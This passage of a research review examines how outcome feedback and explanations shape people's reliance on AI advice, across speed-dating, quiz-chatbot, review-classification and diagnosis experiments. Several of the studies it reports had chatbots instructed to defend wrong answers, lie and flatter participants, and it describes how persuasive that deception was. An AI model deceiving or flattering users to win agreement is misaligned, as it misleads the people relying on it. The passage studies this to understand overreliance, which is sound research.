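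The evidence for the setbacks is more direct than the evidence for growth. The first coefficient shows that reliance carried over from one couple to the next, which could happen without any rise in the average. The experiment's design is better evidence that reliance rose. Participants revised their first prediction before seeing any outcome, so the groups with and without feedback should have started with similar reliance. The higher average with feedback must then have developed during the task, although reliance could have risen after the first few outcomes and stayed level afterward.

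The setbacks resemble behavior that Li and colleagues modeled in people predicting incomes, who were more likely to lose trust after accepting a wrong recommendation than after rejecting one. After bad advice misled them about one couple, participants reacted to their overreliance by giving less weight to the advice about the next, whether or not it was good. With feedback, participants' error on the next couple also rose after such an experience (0.266 to 0.494). Ahn and colleagues attribute this to lost trust in an AI that was usually worth following.

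Some of that rise in error may have another cause, because the next error also tended to be higher among participants without feedback, who couldn't know that the AI had misled them. Their increase was about a third as large (−0.001 to 0.222). The analysis also combined all three explanation groups, so it can't show whether a persuasive chart reduced or increased the loss of trust after a bad prediction.

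### Larger moves and modest gains in accuracy

Feedback changed both how often participants followed the AI and how far they moved. They went past the AI's prediction in 8.48% of cases without feedback and 21.34% with it. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, gives the example of someone who predicts 25%, sees that the AI predicts 50%, and moves to 75%, which is a weight of advice of 2. Participants also moved away from the AI's prediction more often with feedback, in 3.17% of cases without it and 6.57% with it. The average weight of advice does not show this divergence, because moves past the AI's prediction raise the average and moves away from it lower it.

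The gains in accuracy were modest. Ahn and colleagues scored each prediction by its distance from the outcome, counting a second date as 100% and no second date as 0%. After seeing the AI's predictions, participants reduced this error by 14.6% to 17.0% without feedback and by 18.5% to 22.1% with it. The benefit of feedback was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second. Explanations made no detectable difference to error, with or without feedback. However, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found better joint performance in studies that provided both explanations and feedback.

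Even the benefit of feedback depends on how error is measured. Predictions more extreme than the true probability can have a lower expected absolute error, the measure just described. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date. Predicting 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives 0.30. Squaring the error reverses the ranking, with 0.21 for the 70% prediction and 0.30 for the 100% prediction. Since feedback led people to make more extreme predictions, it could lower their absolute error without making them better at judging couples.

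The results fit that explanation. With both experiments combined, feedback had no detectable effect on squared error, which determined participants' pay (−0.087 to 0.078 standard deviations). Ahn and colleagues explain that feedback led to more large errors, which squaring magnifies. By their main measure, performance kept improving until the weight reached about 2, so going somewhat past the AI's prediction also looked harmless. But participants lost pay for large errors and gained nothing measurable from the extra reliance.

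### Was the extra reliance overreliance?

Some increase in reliance on this AI was reasonable, because its predictions were more accurate on average than those participants made alone, and feedback let participants make that comparison. In earlier experiments with speed-dating data from the same source, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*) found signs that people compared the model's accuracy with their own. Their participants made 40 predictions without learning any individual outcome, but halfway through they learned how accurate they and the model had been so far. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to trust the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen well short of its advertised accuracy. The experiments included no explanations.

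However, the increase in weight with feedback may not all reflect trust in the AI. Participants in the study by Ahn and colleagues made all their first predictions before they saw any outcomes. Suppose someone gives a couple a 70% chance, then learns from other couples that shared interests matter less than they thought. When the couple comes up again, this person might lower the prediction to 40% without relying on the AI. If the AI also predicts 40%, the change counts as a weight of 1. The study had no group that received feedback and revised its predictions without AI advice, which would have shown how often this happened.

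Noisy outcomes made it harder to learn when to distrust the AI. Whether two people want to meet again depends on many things that a table of ratings doesn't include, so even the best possible prediction will sometimes look wrong. The AI also misjudged only about two couples in ten, so participants had little chance to notice which local charts went with errors. The results are therefore weak evidence about what people could learn from explanations when errors are frequent and outcomes are clear.

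Ahn and colleagues did not split weight of advice by whether the advice was right because they wanted to measure trust separately from performance. They measured trust by weight of advice and performance by error. Earlier researchers had measured "trust calibration", which combines how much people follow an AI with whether they follow it in the right cases. Ahn and colleagues argue that this composite makes trust and performance difficult to separate. Their approach suited a study of whether people adopt AI, and it let them show that reliance can rise much more than accuracy.

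But the average weight people give to advice, like an overall acceptance rate, can't show whether overreliance rose. If 80% of the advice is good and feedback raises the average weight from 0.5 to 0.6, people might now give 0.6 to all advice, or 0.7 to good advice and 0.2 to bad. If they gave 0.5 to all advice before, overreliance rose in the first case and fell in the second.

The counts that Ahn and colleagues report give a rough idea of how often participants followed harmful advice. Every outcome was either 0% or 100%, so a participant who moved toward the AI's prediction ended up further from the outcome only if the AI's prediction was less accurate than their own initial one. A worse prediction therefore usually means that the participant followed harmful advice, though it can also mean that they moved away from good advice. The table shows the share of predictions that participants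 left unchanged and the share that they made worse, with both experiments combined.

| | Bare | Global explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, no feedback | 21.8% | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| Unchanged, feedback | 19.6% | 19.8% | 19.1% |
| Made worse, no feedback | 21.4% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| Made worse, feedback | 23.4% | 22.1% | 22.3% |

Without feedback, participants who saw explanations were about 5 percentage points less likely to leave their prediction unchanged, and about 3 points more likely to make it worse, than those who saw only the advice. With feedback, the first difference disappeared and the second reversed slightly, as we would expect if feedback eroded the effect of explanations. This happened partly because feedback made people more responsive to advice without explanations, and partly because it made them less responsive to explained advice.

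This pattern is only tentative evidence, because Ahn and colleagues did not test for it and suggestive patterns are easy to find in a table after the fact. The estimated effect of explanations on harmful revisions was 4.0 points lower with feedback than without it, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −7.6 to −0.4 if every case is treated as independent. But each participant contributed about six cases, and some people probably revise more readily than others, so the true interval is wider and may well include zero.

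Harmful revisions also increased error more when participants received feedback. Among predictions that got worse, error rose by an average of 68.2% for participants who saw local explanations without feedback and 73.9% for those who saw them with feedback. For global explanations, the increases were 60.8% without feedback and 71.3% with it. Participants who saw both explanations and outcomes may still have followed bad advice slightly less often. Ahn and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could test both patterns properly by separating the cases in which the AI was closer to the outcome from those in which the participant was.

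## Experiments with chatbots that argue for right and wrong answers

The speed-dating study could not show directly whether feedback changed overreliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with definite answers and set in advance how often the AI would be right. Instead of a bar chart, participants got a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer and replied to their objections. One of the four experiments also included advice alone, with and without feedback, so it allows the four-group comparison, with conversation serving as the explanation.

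### The questions and the conversations

The researchers wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (the correct answer is forward). In a preliminary test, 90 students answered 47% of the questions correctly on average, slightly worse than guessing.

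Participants first answered all 30 questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions in a chat with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and answered each again afterward. Participants knew that their "advisor" might sometimes be wrong, but they did not know that the researchers had told it which answer to defend. The researchers also told it to build rapport and allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted little more than a minute and had about six messages.

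The first four conversations established the chatbot's track record. It argued for the right answer in all four, two, or none of them, depending on the participant's group. The participant had felt sure of their answers to all four questions, but only two were correct. In every group, the chatbot agreed with the participant's first answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed with them.

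In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. In the first two experiments, they chose a question that the participant had been very unsure about. The chatbot's answer was right for about half the participants and wrong for the rest.

### Reliance after four right or four wrong answers

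In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer right after each revised answer. In Experiment 2, 128 students from the same university did the same task but did not see the correct answers until the session ended. Neither experiment tested advice without an explanation. The table shows how many participants switched to the chatbot's answer after the fifth conversation.

| | Right four times | Right twice | Never right |
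|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Experiment 1) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No feedback (Experiment 2) | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right, but with feedback the wrong chatbot was much less persuasive. The gap between the two chatbots was significantly larger in the experiment with feedback, although the two experiments took place at different times and may have drawn somewhat different students.

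Reliance changed gradually as participants saw more outcomes. When the chatbot disagreed with the participant, the always-right chatbot persuaded people 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. The rate fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right chatbot and from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one. When participants received no feedback, Jones and colleagues found no systematic change in any group.

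The share of participants who followed the always-wrong chatbot then rose back to 61% on the fifth question, because they had little confidence in their own answer to it. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would switch answers by chance about 40% of the time. Most participants followed the chatbot even though they had noticed its poor record and rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

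Users may have some reason to keep following an AI after seeing it make mistakes. A user who starts with the Beta(8, 2) belief described earlier and then sees four errors still expects the AI to be right 57% of the time (8 out of 14). For someone with almost no idea of the answer, following such an AI is little different from guessing. Jones and colleagues suggest instead that a fluent argument may distract people from the AI's record. Both explanations could be true, and only a group given advice without arguments could help separate them.

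The table counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, since the chatbot's advice on the fifth and final question was right about half the time. When that advice was wrong, 96% of the students who had seen the chatbot get every earlier question right overrelied on it by switching to its answer, as did 71% of those who had seen it get two right.

A longer quiz gave a different result for people without feedback. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten questions while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, or another person argued for the right or the wrong answer. Participants did not learn the correct answers until the end, and all the advice came with arguments. Claude began about 13 percentage points more persuasive than the human partners but lost about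 1 point of that lead with each question. People followed its false advice less and less often but kept following its true advice at about the same rate.

The people in this quiz were probably better able to catch errors on their own than the students in Experiments 1 and 2. Those who took the quiz without a partner got 70% of the questions right, compared with 49% for the students before any advice. The best scorers could also win a bonus, and everyone knew that the partner's input might not be helpful. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that people who had resisted one of Claude's false arguments complied less later. Resisting may have taught them something, but naturally skeptical people would show the same pattern because they would resist throughout.

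### Conversation compared with a bare hint

Experiment 3 is the most relevant to the acceptance boost. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answer after each question or not, to have an AI that was right on all four early questions or on none, and to receive its advice as a conversation or as a hint. The hint was a bare recommendation, a single line naming the answer that the AI said was correct, with no reasons. The experiment therefore makes the four-group comparison twice, once with the AI that was right on all four early questions and once with the AI that was right on none.

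This time the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Anyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, which is overreliance in the strict sense Schemmer and colleagues used.

| | Bare hint | Conversation | Boost in points | Boost in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, no feedback | 16% | 48% | 32 | 1.58 |
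| Always wrong, feedback | 6% | 21% | 15 | 1.43 |
| Always right, no feedback | 19% | 38% | 19 | 0.96 |
| Always right, feedback | 25% | 67% | 42 | 1.81 |

The percentages are Jones and colleagues' results. The two boost columns are simple arithmetic on those percentages and do not appear in their paper.

Feedback reduced overreliance when the chatbot had always been wrong and increased it when the chatbot had always been right. After a record of wrong answers, 21% of participants with feedback accepted the chatbot's final false claim, compared with 48% of those without. After a record of right answers, 67% accepted it with feedback and 38% without. The effect of feedback differed significantly between the two records (p < .001). Averaged over both records, participants accepted the false claim about 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without.

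Participants who accepted a false claim after the chatbot had been right on every earlier question had good reason to do so. They had confidently disagreed with it on two of those questions and found out each time that it was right. They had learned from this feedback to doubt their own confidence as well as to trust the AI.

The rise from 38% to 67% also qualifies a conclusion that Jones and colleagues draw from their experiments, that people start with high trust in chatbots and then lose it rather than gain more. In Experiment 2, people switched about 90% of the time without any feedback, so a good record could hardly increase switching. A good record made a large difference when the researchers asked about answers that people held firmly.

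### Did feedback shrink the boost?

When the AI had a bad record, feedback on outcomes cut the explanations' boost from 32 to 15 percentage points. When it had a good record, feedback raised the boost from 19 to 42 points. If these figures are right, seeing outcomes makes explanations less persuasive when the AI keeps failing and more persuasive when it keeps succeeding.

The halving of conversation's boost nearly disappears in log-odds, where the boost falls only from 1.58 to 1.43, because the same shift in log-odds changes fewer decisions when almost everyone already rejects the advice. If conversation had kept the weight it had without feedback, acceptance of the always-wrong hints would have risen from 6% to about 24%, close to the observed 21%. Participants who had seen the chatbot fail four times may therefore have distrusted the AI in general without discounting its arguments in particular.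 For the always-right AI, the same calculation gives about 47%, well below the observed 67%, so the boost's growth after a good record is harder to explain by the choice of scale.

The two changes are suggestive, but either could be due to chance. The researchers tested whether the effect of feedback on the boost differed between the two records, and this three-way interaction was not significant (p = .313). A rough calculation from the average group size of 52 or 53 gives 95% intervals that both include zero, at −38 to 4 points for the change after a bad record and −1 to 47 points for the change after a good one.

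A few participants can change these numbers a lot. About three participants (6%) accepted the final hint from an always-wrong AI. If one more had accepted it, the boost in log-odds would have been about 1.1 instead of 1.43, and if one fewer had, about 1.85.

The groups without feedback show how much noise there is. Nobody told these participants whether the AI was right, and its record had no significant effect on how often they switched, yet the boost was 32 points in one group and 19 in the other. The average is about 26 points, or 1.27 in log-odds. Compared with that average, a bad record with feedback still lowers the boost to 15 percentage points, but slightly raises it in log-odds.

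The four earlier questions also give little sign that people learned to discount conversational advice. Among participants who received feedback and disagreed with an always-wrong AI, acceptance of its conversational advice fell from 61% on the first question to 42% on the fourth, while acceptance of its hints fell from 29% to 4%. The gap was therefore 32 points before anyone had seen an outcome and 38 points after three outcomes. It should have narrowed if feedback had been making the arguments less persuasive, though each percentage is based on only about two dozen people.

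Jones and colleagues favor a simple explanation in which participants learned how good a cue the AI's answer was, as they might with any other cue, and conversation separately added persuasive force. A good record also helped bare hints, and its effects on hints and conversation did not differ significantly. The secondary measure, change in participants' confidence, fits this explanation less well. With feedback, the difference in this measure between a good and a bad record was 37 points for conversation and 18 for hints, a gap that was just significant (p = .049). The three-way interaction on this measure fell just short of significance (p = .059).

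### Arguments for true and false answers

A chatbot's argument could also help people notice that it is wrong. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, before the chatbot had a track record, it changed people's minds 84% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 57% when it argued for the false one (88% and 54% in Experiment 2 alone). Participants were therefore already distinguishing good advice from bad. But in Experiment 2, the gap between these rates did not grow over the four early conversations, and it had disappeared by the fifth question, when participants were unsure of their own answers.

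People's confidence in their first answer explains much of that disappearance. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. The difference came mainly from people who were confident and correct, who were hard to mislead. People who are unsure of an answer have little to check an argument against, and they are also the most likely to ask an AI.

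In Experiment 3, conversation persuaded people more often than hints did. In the groups without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of people on the early questions when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. Hints persuaded 25% when true and 32% when false, so people could not tell good hints from bad ones. Compared with hints, conversation increased justified reliance by 56 percentage points and overreliance by 16.

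The same groups give conflicting evidence on whether people get better at this without feedback. In Experiment 3, unlike Experiment 2, arguments for the right answer were not detectably more persuasive than arguments for the wrong one in the first conversation (65% against 59%), but their advantage grew significantly over the next three. Most of the growth seems to come from the always-right chatbot, which persuaded 65% of those who disagreed with it on the first question and 100% on the fourth, though the last figure comes from only 18 conversations. The researchers had not planned this analysis in either experiment, and neither result is strong enough to outweigh the other.

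Participants without feedback often rejected the always-wrong chatbot's false claims on the early questions, but on the last question they followed it at least as often as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to stand by it, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable until someone confirms the error. In this report's terms, participants could discriminate between claims without becoming calibrated to the AI.

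An attentive reader could have used several signs to tell when the AI was defending a false answer. The AI relied more on mathematics and general principles when it defended a true answer, and was more likely to begin by acknowledging that the participant's view was understandable when it defended a false one. It also made false statements in 94% of conversations in which it defended a false answer, compared with 7% when it defended a true one. These counts are based on a language model's labels of the transcripts, and the model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

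Other experiments have found less benefit from such arguments, or none. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people question an AI that defended either the true or the false answer to a question about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 49% after it. Each person judged only one question, so they could not learn from the AI's track record, and the comparison did not include advice without an explanation. In Experiment 1, too, accuracy on the last question went from 51% to 47%. When an AI defends true and false answers equally often, people can change their minds substantially without becoming more accurate overall.

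*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive written explanations changed people's beliefs about news headlines more than honest ones did, for both true and false headlines. The later chatbot experiments show no such general advantage for deception. The materials differed in many ways, but one plausible reason is that people can question a chatbot, unlike a written explanation, and a false position may become harder to defend as the conversation goes on.

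### AI advisors and human advisors

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisors who received the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Of the 386 participants, all adults in the United States, 263 received advice and the others gave it. The advisor was right on either four or two of the early questions. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answer after each question, and nobody received a bare hint, so the experiment does not directly measure the boost. Participants were about equally sure of their answers to the early and final questions, so changes over the session are easier to interpret than in the earlier experiments.

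| Switched after the fifth conversation | Right four times | Right twice |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisor | 90% | 55% |
| Human advisor | 51% | 45% |

The record made a large difference for AI advisors but no significant difference for human advisors, and the two effects differed significantly (p = .002). The AI was also more persuasive before it had any record. When advisor and participant disagreed on the first question, 83% of participants switched to the AI's answer, compared with 50% for a human's. Nobody told participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognized it as an AI.

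It is unclear whether the perfect record increased trust in the AI or only preserved it. In the preregistered comparison, trust rose from 83% on the first question to 90% on the last, but the increase was not statistically significant. This comparison was biased against finding an increase, because most of the advice on the first question was true, while only half of the advice on the last question was. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, found a significant increase from 74% to 90% (p = .041). A third version of the analysis gave a weaker result (p = .098).

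The human advisors may have received less credit for being right because they gave bad reasons. Even when they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One explained the balloon question by saying that helium "makes it defy gravity". Participants noticed that both human and AI advisors with perfect records were seldom wrong, but they judged only the AI more reliable as a result. Jones and colleagues also consider whether people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so treat a machine's past performance as a better guide to its future performance.

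If the first account is right, outcomes and explanations interact, which Experiment 3 could not show because it gave hints without explanations. A good record would make people more receptive to an advisor only if the advisor's reasons also sounded competent. Feedback might then do less to make people receptive to an AI that gave right answers but explained them badly than to one that gave no reasons.

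### What a conversation contains besides reasons

The boost in Experiment 3 is the effect of the whole conversation, not just the reasons GPT-4.5 gave. It also answered objections, adapted to what people wrote and flattered them. The odds that people ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message flattered them, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Participants who saw a hint got none of this. A third version of the advice, with one written argument and no chance to reply, would have separated the effect of the reasons from that of the rest of the conversation.

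The chat format may affect trust even when the information is similar. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) let people explore explanations of an AI's predictions either by conversation or on a dashboard. The conversation group trusted the AI more and understood it better, but both groups clearly overrelied on it. We therefore can't assume that results for chatbots also hold for the bar charts and highlighted words used in most experiments on explained advice.

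Conversation could also weaken the AI's case. Across the four experiments, the AI conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer, and it did so more often late in the session. Once it had conceded, it almost never persuaded anyone. If feedback on an always-wrong chatbot encouraged participants to argue harder, and the chatbot conceded more often as a result, part of the fall in the boost would come from the chatbot's behavior rather than from anything participants had learned about its arguments.

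The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, who earned no extra money for correct answers and may have had little reason to think hard. Feedback also changed reliance on the AI among the older adults in Experiment 4, which is some evidence that this effect isn't limited to students. But the boost depends on comparisons with no feedback and with bare hints, and only students took part in those.

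The records were also extreme. If an AI is right 80% of the time and its errors fall at random, its first four answers will all be right for about 41% of users and all wrong for 0.16%. The always-right groups are therefore the better guide to early experience with a decent AI, and in those groups feedback increased overreliance on explained advice. Over a longer period, most users would see mostly successes and some failures. Experiments 1 and 4 included a chatbot that was right half the time, but neither compared it with a bare hint, so the boost after a mixed record is unknown.

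## Reliance followed over many trials and several sessions

Several experiments have followed people for longer than the five questions of the chatbot experiments. None varied whether participants learned the outcomes, so they can't show the effect of feedback. But they can show whether explanations still raise acceptance of wrong advice among people who see every outcome, and how reliance changes over the trials.

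### When everyone sees the answers

Explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice even when they learn after every decision whether they were right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering questions from the American law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer each time, and it was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 test questions.

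Participants learned immediately after each decision whether they had been correct. For the reviews, which had two possible answers, this also revealed whether Marvin had been right. The test questions had four options, so someone who rejected Marvin's answer and was wrong could not always tell whether Marvin had been right.

The comparison group saw Marvin's answer and a confidence score, but no reasons. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the test questions, one of the researchers wrote up to two sentences supporting the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

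When Marvin was right, people who saw reasons for its answer were more accurate than people who saw only the answer and the confidence score. When Marvin was wrong, they were less accurate on the beer reviews and the test questions. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy on the beer reviews was 88% with explanations and 89% without. The beer reviews had only two possible answers, so lower accuracy when Marvin was wrong means that people accepted more of its wrong recommendations. Explanations therefore still increased acceptance on that task, even with feedback. They probably did on the test questions too, although a few people may have rejected Marvin's wrong answer and picked another wrong one. Bansal and colleagues report significance tests for differences in overall accuracy, but not for this split between right and wrong advice.

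The results are averages over the whole session, so they don't show whether the boost faded. A boost of 12 percentage points in the first half and none in the second would give the same average as a steady 6 points. Anyone could use the published data to calculate the boost for each wrong recommendation in turn. But every participant in a task saw the items in the same order, so a smaller boost on later errors might only mean that those errors were easier to spot. The estimate would also be rough. Assuming that people accept about 40% of wrong recommendations, with about 100 people per group and four reviews with wrong recommendations in each half, the margin of error on the change in the boost would be around 10 points.

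Feedback may have done little here because Marvin was usually right. A user with a Beta(8, 2) prior, who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, expects 83% after seeing it get 42 reviews right and 8 wrong. Feedback may also have encouraged careless reading. Among participants who said they used the highlights, 27% on the beer reviews and 32% on the book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. Someone who stops at a highlighted sentence of praise will miss a scathing ending, but a person who skims and agrees with Marvin is still right on 42 reviews out of 50. Participants did have a reason to look for errors, though, because they earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by just following an AI that was right 84% of the time.

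The AI's confidence score was a useful warning sign for participants. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 96% of the half of its predictions with higher confidence scores and 72% of the rest, which contained seven of its eight errors. The researchers coded 409 comments about how people had used the AI. Of these, 90 mentioned confidence, and about a quarter of those 90 gave a threshold below which the person grew wary. Only 17 people said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

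The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when Marvin was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that Marvin got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less. One participant took Marvin's advice for a few rounds and "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". About 30% of people on this task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the test questions. Seeing outcomes may have made the explanations less persuasive, but people could also have noticed such obvious errors without feedback. On the beer reviews, at least one participant began to follow Marvin every time after feedback showed that they had gotten several reviews wrong alone.

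Later work makes the boost look less dependable. Cohen and colleagues found in 2026 that written explanations helped students reject wrong answers to the same kind of test question. ChatGPT-5 wrote their explanations, whereas Bansal and colleagues had written the best case they could for each wrong answer. Flaws may be easier to spot in a model's ordinary attempt to justify a mistake.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision in their 2021 paper, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, but found no boost. They had 300 people predict either whether a criminal defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a simple rule explaining it. Everyone did 10 practice trials and 50 test trials, and learned after each one whether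 they had chosen correctly. The AI was right about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending, so a typical participant who saw its predictions encountered about 8 errors on incomes or 15 on reoffending.

Participants followed the AI's correct predictions more often than its wrong ones. Explanations made no significant difference to how often they followed the AI (p = .62) or to how well they told its correct predictions from its wrong ones. This result would be expected if feedback had removed an increase in reliance caused by the explanations, but also if the rules shown as explanations had never persuaded anyone. People who saw the rules did not take measurably longer to decide, so some may barely have read them. The researchers also designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, several times as large as those Ahn and colleagues estimated for explanations in the speed-dating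 study.

Alufaisan and colleagues point out that earlier experiments differed in whether they gave participants feedback. Of the five they discuss that compared explained with unexplained predictions, two told participants whether their decisions were correct, and neither found that explanations improved decisions. Two of the other three found an improvement. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that feedback made the difference. It also concerns accuracy, which can stay the same while overreliance rises, as happened with the beer reviews.

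### Reliance from one trial to the next

Even without feedback, people may rely on an AI more as a session goes on. In the 2023 paper *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues suspected that long experiments produce some of the overreliance they measure, because tired participants stop checking the AI's suggestions. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each subject's occupation from five options. An AI suggested an occupation above each biography, and about half of the participants also saw the words behind its suggestion highlighted. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

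The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, put exactly one wrong suggestion in each block, and randomized the order. Each block therefore gave a new measurement of overreliance, which makes the experiment unusually good for tracking it. Some participants did all ten blocks in one sitting, while others waited at least an hour between blocks. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues' regression on the results.

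| Acceptance of wrong suggestions | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| One sitting, with or without explanations | 47% | 60% |
| Separate sessions, with explanations | 58% | 71% |
| Separate sessions, without explanations | 56% | 51% |

In one sitting, overreliance rose by about 13 points, while the time spent on each biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether this was because people got tired or because they came to trust the AI. Either way, if overreliance stays level in an experiment with feedback, the feedback may have prevented a rise.

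In the separate sessions, the boost grew from about 2 points to about 20. That would mean explanations become more harmful with repeated use when nobody corrects the AI, but the evidence is weak. Each group had about a dozen people, and each person saw one wrong suggestion per block, so one person could shift a group's rate by about 8 points. The researchers also chose which interactions to include after looking at the data. When they compared participants' overall rates of overreliance instead, they found no significant effect of explanations and no sign that this effect depended on the sessions (p = .347).

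*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on explained and unexplained advice in which 609 people played the manager of a bread store over 30 rounds and could see the outcomes. Each day they decided how many loaves to order before knowing the demand, then could keep their own figure or adopt an algorithm's. They weren't told how demand was distributed, so they had to judge that from experience.

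One group got the algorithm's advice with only general information about it. Three others got an explanation of why the algorithm made its recommendations, how it calculated them, or both. Another group saw the algorithm's total profit so far next to their own. The last two columns show how adoption of the advice compared with the first group's in the first and last rounds with advice, calculated from the rounded coefficients that Altintas and colleagues report.

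| What participants saw | Average adoption | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice without an explanation | 45% | – | – |
| Why the tool recommends what it does | 47% | −5 points | +7 points |
| How it calculates | 40% | −11 points | −2 points |
| Both explanations | 36% | −15 points | −4 points |
| The tool's running profit | 48% | −4 points | +11 points |

Explaining the calculation made people less willing to take the advice. From participants' comments, Altintas and colleagues concluded that people who understood the method thought they could do better themselves, but only 52 of the 609 earned more than the tool. This effect of the explanation shrank over the 30 rounds, as it should if people gradually learned from their profits that the algorithm did better than they did.

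But the group that saw the running profit drifted upward just as much, though it had no explanation to get used to. All four gaps are measured against the same comparison group of 95 people, so a decline in that group alone would produce the whole pattern. Most of the running-profit group joined the study four months after the others, which makes comparisons with it weaker. The change over time was not statistically significant for the group that learned how the tool calculates.

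The experiment shows how outcomes can turn people away from good advice. It provides little evidence about overreliance, because following the algorithm's advice was nearly always wise. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half of the participants and between 50 and 950 for the rest. However good the algorithm, an order in the middle of the range would miss demand by an average of 25 loaves in the steady market and 225 in the volatile one. People in the volatile market at first adopted the advice about 27 percentage points more often than people in the steady one, but by the last round they adopted it about 5 points less often. Altintas and colleagues think that participants judged the algorithm by how close it came to the next day's demand, although it was designed to maximize profit over time.

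Showing the tool's running profit reduced some of this noise. People who saw it reported more trust at the end, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 for people who got unexplained advice, but they did not adopt the advice significantly more.

### Explanations at high and low trust

A track record may also alter the effect of explanations by changing how much a person trusts the AI when the explanation appears. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave laypeople 30 school science questions and doctors 30 cases to diagnose. Participants answered each problem alone, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and whether the AI had been right, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence, so each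 person saw about 9 to 11 errors.

Trust at the end of one problem predicted reliance on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These are correlations, and a doctor who generally defers more readily would both report more trust and accept more advice.

The researchers then compared people who never saw explanations, people who always saw them, and people who saw them only when their trust had fallen below 5. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer, with instructions to be convincing even if the answer was wrong. Users therefore had little chance of spotting an error from how confident or polished an explanation was.

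Explanations helped most when people saw them only when their trust in the AI was low. At those moments, explanations reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31%, without an equal rise in overreliance. People who always saw explanations did not benefit in the same way, and doctors who always saw them made less accurate decisions than doctors who never did. In one of the two versions of the science task, people with low trust rejected correct advice more often if they always saw explanations than if they never did.

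Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations stopped trusting them because so many were misleading. That would mean people learned about the explanations directly. But in the other version of the science task and among the doctors, showing explanations all the time helped when trust was low but not overall. The researchers take this as a sign that people with moderate or high trust overrelied on the explanations. If so, explanations still swayed these people even though they saw the answer to every problem.

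Two features of the experiment make this hard to confirm. Participants rated their trust during the task, when explanations could already have changed it, so the low-trust participants in one group may differ from those in another. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding whenever they saw an explanation. In a separate experiment, a forced 10-second pause without any explanation reduced inappropriate reliance at high trust. Some of the apparent effect of explanations may therefore come from the extra time to think. Srinivasan and Thomason report results by level of trust, not by trial, so it is also unclear whether explanations lost their influence between the first problem and the thirtieth.

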